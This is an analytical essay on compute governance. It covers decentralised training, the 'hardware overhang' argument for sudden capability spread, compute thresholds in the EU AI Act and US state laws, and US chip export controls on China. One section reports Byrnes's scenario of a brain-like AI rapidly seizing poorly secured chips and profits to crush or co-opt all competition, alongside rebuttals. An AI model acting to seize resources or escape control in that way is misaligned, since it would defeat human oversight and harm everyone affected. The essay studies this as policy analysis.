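To estimate how large a pool of scattered computers could become, Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a GPT-4-sized run. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips and buildings could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both comparisons are loose, because training a model requires a different kind of computing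 from simulating proteins, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and Bitcoin attracted investment by paying the people who ran the machines. Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs have room to grow but probably won't reach the frontier's scale this decade.

Kryś and colleagues found that the main decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025, enough for about one GPT-4-sized training run. The startups' goals included building a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year.

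The trials are good evidence that training can tolerate slow links at the sizes people have tried. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are much larger, because some training ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue that scale helps because their method's quality improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but their largest comparison is at 9 billion parameters and eight groups. The trend towards reinforcement learning may help decentralised projects more, since writing practice answers needs less communication than pre-training. INTELLECT-2 showed that hundreds of machines can do this together, but not that the result is a better model.

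### Governance concerns and replies

Kryś and colleagues worry first about proliferation. Pooled training would let more people build capable models, which would matter most if the companies that now publish open weights stopped doing so.

Their second concern is that nobody could shut down a fully decentralised system. A government can order a company to stop a training run, but a network whose members coordinate directly has nobody to take the order. No project had reached that point when they wrote. Covenant's participants needed no approval, but a government could intervene at Cloudflare, the American company through which they exchanged updates, or at the validator they relied on to choose which updates to use.

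Scattered hardware might also escape registration or compute thresholds. Ansari warns that frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. Barnett lists distributed training among the developments that could weaken compute thresholds. A proposed treaty would require registration of even small clusters and restrict research on distributed training.

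Kryś and colleagues still see a role for compute governance because a given model needs about as much compute under the new methods, even though that compute can be in different places. Developers with many chips therefore keep their advantage, and they can adopt any technique that a decentralised project invents. Fast memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, is also too expensive for most people. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful, and suggest extending them to memory and networking equipment.

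Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Collectively owned models could counter the concentration of power in a few companies, and people could train on private data, such as conversations or data from cars, without handing it to a developer. They take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall and recommend judging it by the risk it adds to what already exists. By that test, it adds little risk while people can download stronger models than any pool has trained. It would add more if the open-weight companies stopped releasing their models, even if the pools made no progress.

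## The argument that a breakthrough on existing hardware would spread capability suddenly

Pooling scattered chips leaves a training run as large as before. A much more efficient method would shrink the run itself, perhaps until it fitted on chips that many organisations already have. If that happened abruptly, the lags measured so far would be a poor guide to how many developers could soon catch up. The argument that it could happen has five steps:

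1. Computing hardware accumulates, because companies keep buying chips for the methods they use today.
2. Someone finds a training method that needs far less compute for the same capability, say a hundredth or a thousandth.
3. Other groups learn the method.
4. They can then reach, on chips already installed, a capability that until then took one of the largest training runs.
5. The number of capable organisations jumps within months, faster than governments can change rules they wrote for a handful of developers.

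If the inventors keep the method secret, the result is one very capable developer instead of many.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that surplus hardware could make AI progress abrupt predates large language models. Several AI researchers had forecast human-level AI before 2060, reasoning that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power within decades and that the software would follow. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what follows if software, rather than hardware, is the obstacle.

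Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They can't run many copies of it, and further progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving while researchers search for the right algorithms, so those who succeed will have far more computing power than one AI needs, a surplus Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang". They can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions, so a late breakthrough would be much more abrupt than an early one. Salamon (2011) also argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AIs far faster than human thought.

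These claims are about running an AI and don't settle how many developers would have one. Sandberg expected strong first-mover advantages and a temptation to neglect safety, which suggests a race with one winner. He also wanted institutions that could limit arms races and the spread of the technology. He mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement but doubted that anyone would want to.

Nick Bostrom brought the hardware overhang to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his framework, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because a project can improve its AI by using more chips. Bostrom argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before a second one started,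 whereas several projects would probably advance side by side if the process took decades.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, applies the idea to training. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way the human brain does, thinks that language models will never become superintelligent (much better than people at nearly everything), but that AI using a different learning algorithm, like the one in the brain's cortex, will. He guesses that training such an AI to human level from scratch would take about one gaming GPU. That might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. He puts the training compute at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's. He thinks that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence.

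Yet Byrnes expects a single AI to become able to crush or co-opt all competition. He thinks this kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within weeks. The world would have no time to adapt, so the first such AI would find many poorly secured chips and unclaimed profits, and each chip it took would help it take more. One commenter replied that a world already full of moderately competent AI hackers would have closed some of those openings. Byrnes thinks a much stronger AI would find new ones.

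Shulman and Sandberg, Bostrom and Byrnes all expect an abrupt breakthrough to favour whoever is first. Only Byrnes says that the means to build the AI would spread widely, and he doesn't think this spread would prevent a single winner.

### How many chips a run would need

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. (The earlier H100 example assumed 30%, which would raise the chip counts here by a third.) A run of that size therefore needs:

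5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 160,000 chips

A 100-fold efficiency gain would cut the requirement from 160,000 chips to 1,600, and a 1,000-fold gain would cut it to 160. Byrnes's estimate of the compute needed for brain-like AI is 25,000 times smaller than Grok 4's compute, equivalent to about six H100s running for 90 days.

The calculation treats all training compute alike, but a run has several phases, and a new method may improve only some of them. If a fraction f of the compute becomes g times more efficient, the number of chips needed is:

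N = 160,000 × (1 − f + f/g)

After a 1,000-fold gain, a training run still needs about 80,000 chips if f is one half, and about 16,000 if f is 90%. The breakthrough has to replace nearly the whole training process to bring a run down to a few hundred chips. The phases of training also differ in how tightly their chips need to be linked, so 1,600 chips in one data centre may be enough where the same number spread over several sites isn't.

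### Who has the chips

The claim that hardware accumulates is the best supported part of the argument. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Allowing for installation time, roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation. The stock had tripled in a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives a similar total for 2025 (18 million) and projects 100 million for 2027.

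The five "hyperscalers", the largest operators of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone has about a quarter, and Chinese companies together have just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Apart from these companies and xAI, all other owners hold about a fifth of the stock, or some 4 million H100-equivalents. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms with their own clusters and scientific laboratories, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them.

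A lab can be a leading developer without owning many chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing capacity each leading lab was using in December 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. These total about 6 million, leaving 6 to 10 million H100-equivalents of operating chips used by others or for other work.

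The number of organisations that could act on a breakthrough depends on how many have, or can rent, enough chips. The table assumes that only these five labs can carry out a Grok 4-sized run today. It extrapolates with the power law from the economic models, in which a g-fold efficiency gain multiplies the number of able actors by g to the power a. Counts of past models gave values of a between 0.5 and 1.2. The table calculates rent at the two prices used earlier, $2 and $5.60 per chip-hour.

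| Efficiency gain | H100s for 90 days | Rent | Runs that would fit at once on chips the five labs don't use | Organisations able to do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 160,000 | $0.7–1.9 billion | 40–60 | 5 |
| 100-fold | 1,600 | $7–19 million | 4,000–6,000 | 50–1,250 |
| 1,000-fold | 160 | $0.7–1.9 million | 40,000–60,000 | 160–20,000 |

The ranges in the last column are too wide to use as forecasts, and the exponents come from counts of models rather than organisations. But even the low estimate for a 100-fold gain is ten times today's number.

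Renting would be harder than the table suggests, because the chips are already in use. Epoch AI reports that supply was tight in 2026 and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30%. If a thousand organisations each wanted 1,600 H100s, they would need 1.6 million, at least a tenth of the stock operating at the end of 2025, and would have to outbid current users. That would slow newcomers down, though many companies could still afford a few million dollars at twice the price.

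### Whether a gain that large could come suddenly

Gradual progress would also cut the compute needed for a training run a hundredfold, in 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year or 2 years if it improved tenfold each year. After a breakthrough, the same cut would take only the months an organisation needs to learn the method and train a model.

Most measured algorithmic gains have been gradual. The largest, from the switch to the transformer, was greater for larger training runs. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so every developer could use it from the start, yet by the end of 2023 only three had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

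AlexNet is a better precedent for the argument. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained this image classifier on two gaming GPUs and won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The GPUs had been on sale for some time, and the researchers needed only a better way of using them. But large companies soon hired people who knew the method and ran it on many more chips.

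Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His main evidence that one is possible in AI is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and it learned to do science and build companies without changes to that design. No one knows how the cortex does this, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He also argues that simple ideas can be hard to find, such as mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight.

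The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that researchers will go from a useless version to a good one in a single step. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on Byrnes's post. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, perhaps combined with language models, and to need a great deal of compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time.

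Byrnes replied that the new method would do nothing that language models can't until it was almost complete. He estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch and needed little extra work to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated from results in Go that the same step takes about 30 to 300 times more compute, which is like going from a run on 160 chips to one on 5,000 to 50,000.

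The two also disagree about what a partial copy of the brain could do. One commenter supported Greenblatt by noting that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must contain many parts that were useful individually. Another answered that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not work until the last piece is in place. Neither argument is conclusive, but the history of AI so far better supports Greenblatt's, because new methods mostly arrived in weak versions first.

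Bostrom suggested that AI might be a single leap of software insight away from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this only restates the hypothesis and gives no evidence for it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. The same objection applies to the second step of the argument about spreading capability. A 100-fold breakthrough is possible, but the measurements give no reason to expect one in any particular year.

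### Whether others would learn the method

Byrnes's figure of tens of thousands of actors applies only once the method is known. He has some reason to expect it to become known, since he thinks the researchers most likely to find it work on small experimental models and publish their papers and code. He also says a careful developer could slow down and test its AI only if it kept the algorithm secret and was far ahead of everyone else.

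Frontier developers publish much less, but followers have still rediscovered methods. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced one. However, everyone knew from OpenAI's announcement that reasoning training worked. If a developer found a 100-fold saving in compute and kept it secret, rivals might see only that its models had become better or cheaper. Barnett adds that few researchers can currently advance the frontier. That could make a secret easier to keep, though any of them who changes employer may take it along.

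Finding such a breakthrough may depend on compute, as the largest past advances did. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. By the estimate above, that is nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 500 experiments of 1,600 chips each at once. A small laboratory can test only a few ideas at that scale. But a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a brain performs in a lifetime, costs about $200,000 now and will cost about $30,000 in five years. If the missing algorithm learns as efficiently as a person does, university groups can already afford to look for it.

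### What the leaders would do with the same method

Leading labs could also use a public method, and the performance effect would then apply: they could use the efficiency gain to train more capable models. With a 100-fold gain, a lab with 160,000 chips could do a training run that would have taken 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the old method. Newcomers would match Grok 4, while the leader would train with 100 times Grok 4's effective compute.

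Leaders may also end up with a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so a 20% share would double in two and a half years. Everyone else's compute would still grow about twelvefold in that time, because the world's total would grow nearly sixteenfold. The leaders' growing share therefore wouldn't prevent a breakthrough from reaching many organisations, but it would make the leaders harder to overtake.

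Leading labs also have a surplus of chips after training that Sandberg's two cases don't cover. Training a model today takes far more hardware than running it. If each copy needs 40 chips, a lab that finishes training on 160,000 can run 4,000 copies on the same chips the next day. This overhang requires no breakthrough, and it benefits the cluster's owner most. If the copies can do AI research, they may also find the next efficient method.

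### Whether rules could keep up

Organisations would need time to learn a new method and then perhaps three months to train. Governments would therefore have less than a year to react, but the concentration of chips would help them. Most chips are in relatively few large data centres, and newcomers who rent have to go through a cloud company. Five companies own most of the chips, so a government could ask them to check who rents 1,600 chips for three months. Partly for this reason, Barnett recommends that states limit direct sales to small buyers and promote remote access instead.

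This works less well at 160 chips, which draw about 0.2 megawatts and would be an ordinary order for a cloud company. It doesn't work at all for chips outside the companies' control. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. After a 100-fold gain, those would be enough for 20 to 60 runs of Grok 4's size, depending on the mix of the two chips. Barnett, citing the 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, even though most are in the US. After a breakthrough, a regulator's concern is the absolute number of chips it can't see, which can rise even as their share of the total falls.

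Byrnes is more pessimistic. He thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what they run, because the dangerous training runs wouldn't need them. Controlling the research would be no easier, in his view, since it would mean regulating people who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

### When a breakthrough disperses leadership

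The outcome depends on whether the method becomes public, whether it works at small scale, and whether it keeps improving with more compute.

| The new method | Who can match the old frontier | Who leads afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public, works at small scale, gains little from extra compute | Many organisations | Many organisations |
| Public, works at small scale, improves with extra compute | Many organisations | Developers with the most chips |
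| Public, pays off only at large scale | Developers with the most chips | Developers with the most chips |
| Secret | The existing leaders and the inventor | The inventor, if it has enough chips and engineers |

Leadership spreads to more developers only when a public method gains little from extra compute, a condition called *cheap lead*. AlexNet's method worked at small scale and improved with more chips, so the lead soon passed to companies that had them. The transformer's benefits came mostly at large scale. If a new method resembles either of them, the same few companies will probably keep the lead. But if it works like AlexNet's, the number of organisations that can match last year's best model could still jump, and a rule meant to keep that capability from particular people would then fail.

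A secret method could put a small group in the lead, but whether it stays there depends on how fast it can use its head start. Rivals took about four months to follow OpenAI into reasoning models. If the inventor of a new method needed two years to build a lead nobody could overcome, several rivals would probably have the method by then. If it needed only a few weeks, as Byrnes thinks possible, rivals would be too late even if they all had enough chips.

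## How laws and export controls based on compute have fared

Nobody has yet found a breakthrough that sharply reduces the compute advanced AI needs, but one would undermine rules that governments have already written. A compute threshold imposes a duty on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of operations, so it works only while the models that worry a government take more than that to train. An export control keeps advanced chips out of a country, and it works only while developers there need those chips to keep up.

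### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in this total, along with the main training run. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

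The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use compute for two further decisions. They set 10²³ FLOP of training compute as the indicative threshold at which a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing Llama 2's safety training, which researchers did for $200, took far less compute than that.

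The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about model security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is too early to know what the requests will lead to.

The United States first tried a higher threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Cloud providers also had to report clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at peak performance, which is the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the number used to train GPT-4.5.

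President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Developers also had to report runs they were planning, so the order may have produced some reports. Ansari takes the order as proof that compute reporting is administratively workable, while conceding that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be. The order is weak evidence even of workability, because no model publicly known to exceed the threshold was released in the fifteen months it was in force.

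The order is no longer in force, but states still use its 10²⁶ figure. Illinois adopted the same figure, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out, and California and New York also use it.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other test | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate models below the line | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
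| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Separate line for clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

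The three state laws mostly require disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further by requiring audits under the law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires independent annual audits from 2028.

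By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 known models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only three trained with more than 10²⁶. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Why legislators added revenue

California's bill first defined a large developer by compute alone. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September, according to the committee's analysis of *SB 53* (2025), opponents had won several more changes. The revenue threshold rose to $500 million, and the bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold. The state's attorney general could no longer change by regulation who was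 covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would write yearly recommendations to the legislature.

New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the act also covered developers who spent at least $5 million on distillation, which means transferring a frontier model's capabilities to a smaller one. In March 2026 Governor Hochul signed amendments that replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

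The way legislators combined the revenue and compute tests suggests a worry that compute alone would catch firms too small to bear the paperwork, rather than a general loss of confidence in compute. A developer owes the full set of duties only if it meets both tests, so the revenue test can take companies out of the law's scope but can't bring in a company that built a dangerous model with little compute. Legislators did little about the models that compute would miss, and they dropped the provisions that could have covered them (the distillation clause, coverage of smaller models, and the attorney general's power).

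Legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, a database of AI legislation, 2025).

Revenue has an advantage over compute as a threshold because auditors already check it and better algorithms don't reduce it. But a start-up with billions of dollars of investment and no sales would owe only the shorter reports, however large its training run. A revenue test also identifies the companies that can afford to comply, which are not necessarily those with the most capable models.

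The EU rule, by contrast, has no revenue test. Its compute threshold is only a default, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its FLOP count. This makes the EU rule less vulnerable than the other design if advanced models come to need less compute, provided that someone notices a model below the threshold in time to designate it.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main argument for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute has a combination of properties rare among the things a regulator could measure. It correlates with capability and therefore with risk. Unlike a benchmark score, it can be estimated before training starts. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders can in principle check it. A well-placed threshold also exempts nearly all developers.

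They use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. Evaluations of what each model can do then determine what its developer must do. By this standard, a threshold can catch some harmless models and still work, because the evaluations clear them, but missing a dangerous model is a serious failure.

The EU's rule comes closest to this design, since the presumption leads to a risk assessment. The US state laws are further from it, because the same two numbers determine who must assess risks, and nobody examines a model that falls below them.

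### How a capable model ends up below the line

The most general problem is that algorithms become more efficient. Suppose a legislature in 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with more compute could do something worrying. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same capability would take 27 times less compute three years later, and the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to keep covering it. If the legislature instead wanted to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold would have to rise with their training compute. At the 4.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, it would reach about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years. That is more than 2,000 times the other threshold, so no single number could serve both purposes.

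DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a case in point. At an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is just under the EU's line and at less than a tenth of the American one, yet on short hacking tasks it was only about five months behind the closed models. Anyone can download it. (By the EU's method, which counts synthetic data, the official total might come out above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate isn't precise enough to tell.)

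Developers could once easily avoid a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model. All three state laws now count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Cooley notes that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if its first training run stayed under it. This formally closes that gap, but post-training can greatly improve a model while adding little compute, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

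Distillation is harder to regulate by law. The EU counts the computation that produces synthetic training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher model. New York's deleted clause would have covered distillation directly, though only above $5 million. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 4 billion tokens of worked examples, which an outsider could buy for $8,000 at $2 per million tokens. A clause with a lower limit might have covered thousands of harmless projects, and a regulator would still have had to find out whose outputs a developer had used.

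The thresholds don't count the compute used to run a finished model. A developer or user can get better answers from such a model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that a rapid shift towards this kind of scaling would derail regulation based on training compute, because two models trained with the same number of FLOPs could differ greatly in what they do once deployed. He distinguishes it from inference during training, such as when a model writes practice answers for reinforcement learning. The EU and state rules do count that compute towards the training total.

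Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's rule, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary regime all fail to address inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the saving in training compute surely varies by task. Repeated sampling should work best where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof or a working exploit.

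The usual reply is that someone who makes up for a weak model by using a hundred times more computation per answer has to pay for it on every answer, so large-scale use still takes a lot of chips, and cloud companies can see who rents them. Ansari discusses proposals that these companies verify their customers' identity, as banks do. This is easier for training, where a few known customers rent clusters for months, than for inference, which involves a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Identity checks by cloud companies also don't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

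Ansari rates 20 possible controls on inference and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model. Inference rules could therefore complement a compute threshold for commercial services, but they would be weakest for open-weight models, which are also the most likely to fall below the threshold.

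### Whether revision keeps a threshold useful

Defenders of thresholds have always expected to update them. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Article 51 of the AI Act already lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law as algorithms or hardware improve, but it sets no schedule or formula.

The Commission hasn't used that power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note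 from early 2026 listed the review as a priority for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026.

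All the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Raising it would return the EU rule's focus to leading developers, but it would also exempt more of the cheap copies. That may be reasonable, since the copies are hard to regulate anyway. But defenders of the threshold offer periodic revision as an answer to efficiency gains, and upward revisions would move the threshold even further from the models that fall below it because of those gains.

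The American reviews are slower. California's Department of Technology has to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and then every year. SB 53 directs it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, two of the properties that Heim and Koessler attribute to compute. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's first report, which may recommend updates, isn't due until 2028. Illinois's first report isn't due until 2029. Any recommended change would then need action by the state's legislature.

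These laws could also end for reasons unrelated to compute. Executive Order 14110 ended with a change of president, and Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

### US chip controls on China

The export controls are a larger bet on compute than the thresholds, because they are meant to deny compute rather than measure it. They have changed direction several times.

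In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would mostly refuse, to sell China chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with one another quickly. The rule stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 there. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023, the Department dropped link speed from the test and relied on computing performance, which barred the A800 and H800 too.

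Nvidia then designed the H20. Its peak computing speed is about 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, which often matters more for running a finished model (inference). An export rule written around the needs of training therefore still allowed a chip that was good at inference, and the domestic thresholds have a similar gap.

In December 2024, in the Biden administration's last weeks, the Department also restricted sales of the fast memory used in AI chips. In January 2025 it published a "diffusion rule" that would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. The rule would also have restricted exports of model weights for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main provisions applied.

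US policy on chip sales to China changed several times over the same year. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20. In July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has better memory. It is also better than the H800, which the US had barred just over two years earlier for being too powerful. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class.

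Smugglers also brought chips into China, at least 100,000 of them in 2024 by the estimate Epoch AI cites. That is many times the 1,300 or so needed to train V3 in 90 days, but a small share of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025. According to Ansari, for the controls to hold, officials would have to verify who ends up with a chip, detect shipments through third countries, and stop buyers from renting the same chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones. In Ansari's assessment, the controls themselves provide none of this.

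### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies hold about 5% of the world's AI chips, and none is publicly known to have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. After the release of DeepSeek's R1, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that efficiency gains make the controls more important, because developers use the savings to build better models and the side with more chips benefits most. This is the performance effect from the economic models.

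Critics argue that the export controls pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling to China, called the controls a failure in May 2025. The best evidence for this view is DeepSeek's work to overcome the slow links between its H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule.

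DeepSeek could legally buy its H800 chips until the October 2023 rule, so its V3 model shows that the first version of the controls had a gap, not that controls can't work. V3's efficiency was close to the industry trend and needs no special explanation. Companies with plenty of chips also want to save compute, so DeepSeek might have developed most of the same methods without any controls.

The effect of export controls on Chinese AI development can't be measured directly because there is no comparable China that could buy chips freely. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag, seven months on average, uses data that start in 2023, after the first rule took effect, so it has no earlier baseline. France offers a rough comparison. Its developers could buy any chip, yet by mid-2025 they had two models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while China had four. This shows that access to chips isn't sufficient, but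 not how many models Chinese companies, with a bigger home market and more engineers, would have trained with the same access.

According to the catch-up formula, if the controls halved a Chinese developer's compute, its lag would grow by ln(2) divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which its effective compute grows each year. If algorithms improve 3- to 6-fold a year and the developer's physical compute either stays constant or grows 2.25-fold a year, as DeepSeek's did, the delay is three to eight months. The measured lag has varied between 4 and 14 months for many reasons, so an effect of that size could easily go undetected.

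The evidence is still enough to reject two extreme claims, that the controls kept Chinese developers years behind and that they were irrelevant. If they had been irrelevant, people would not have smuggled chips. A narrower gap after the controls were relaxed in 2026 would not show that the relaxation caused it, because budgets, distillation and domestic chips were changing at the same time.

The effect of domestic thresholds is also hard to measure, because the EU's duties apply to every developer that offers a model there, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Economists who study taxes look for people bunching just below a bracket's cutoff, and a cluster of models just under 10²⁵ FLOP would suggest that developers find the duties heavy enough to avoid. V4-Pro is just under the threshold, but one model is not enough to show a pattern. Epoch AI's compute estimates are also too rough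 for outsiders to tell whether a developer deliberately kept a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or it happened to land there.

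## Projections of how long compute-based limits would hold

The thresholds and export controls now in law are only a few years old, so estimates of how long they can work rely on extending past trends. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, projected how fast the cost of a fixed capability would fall and how that would affect compute-based rules.

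### The falling cost of a fixed capability

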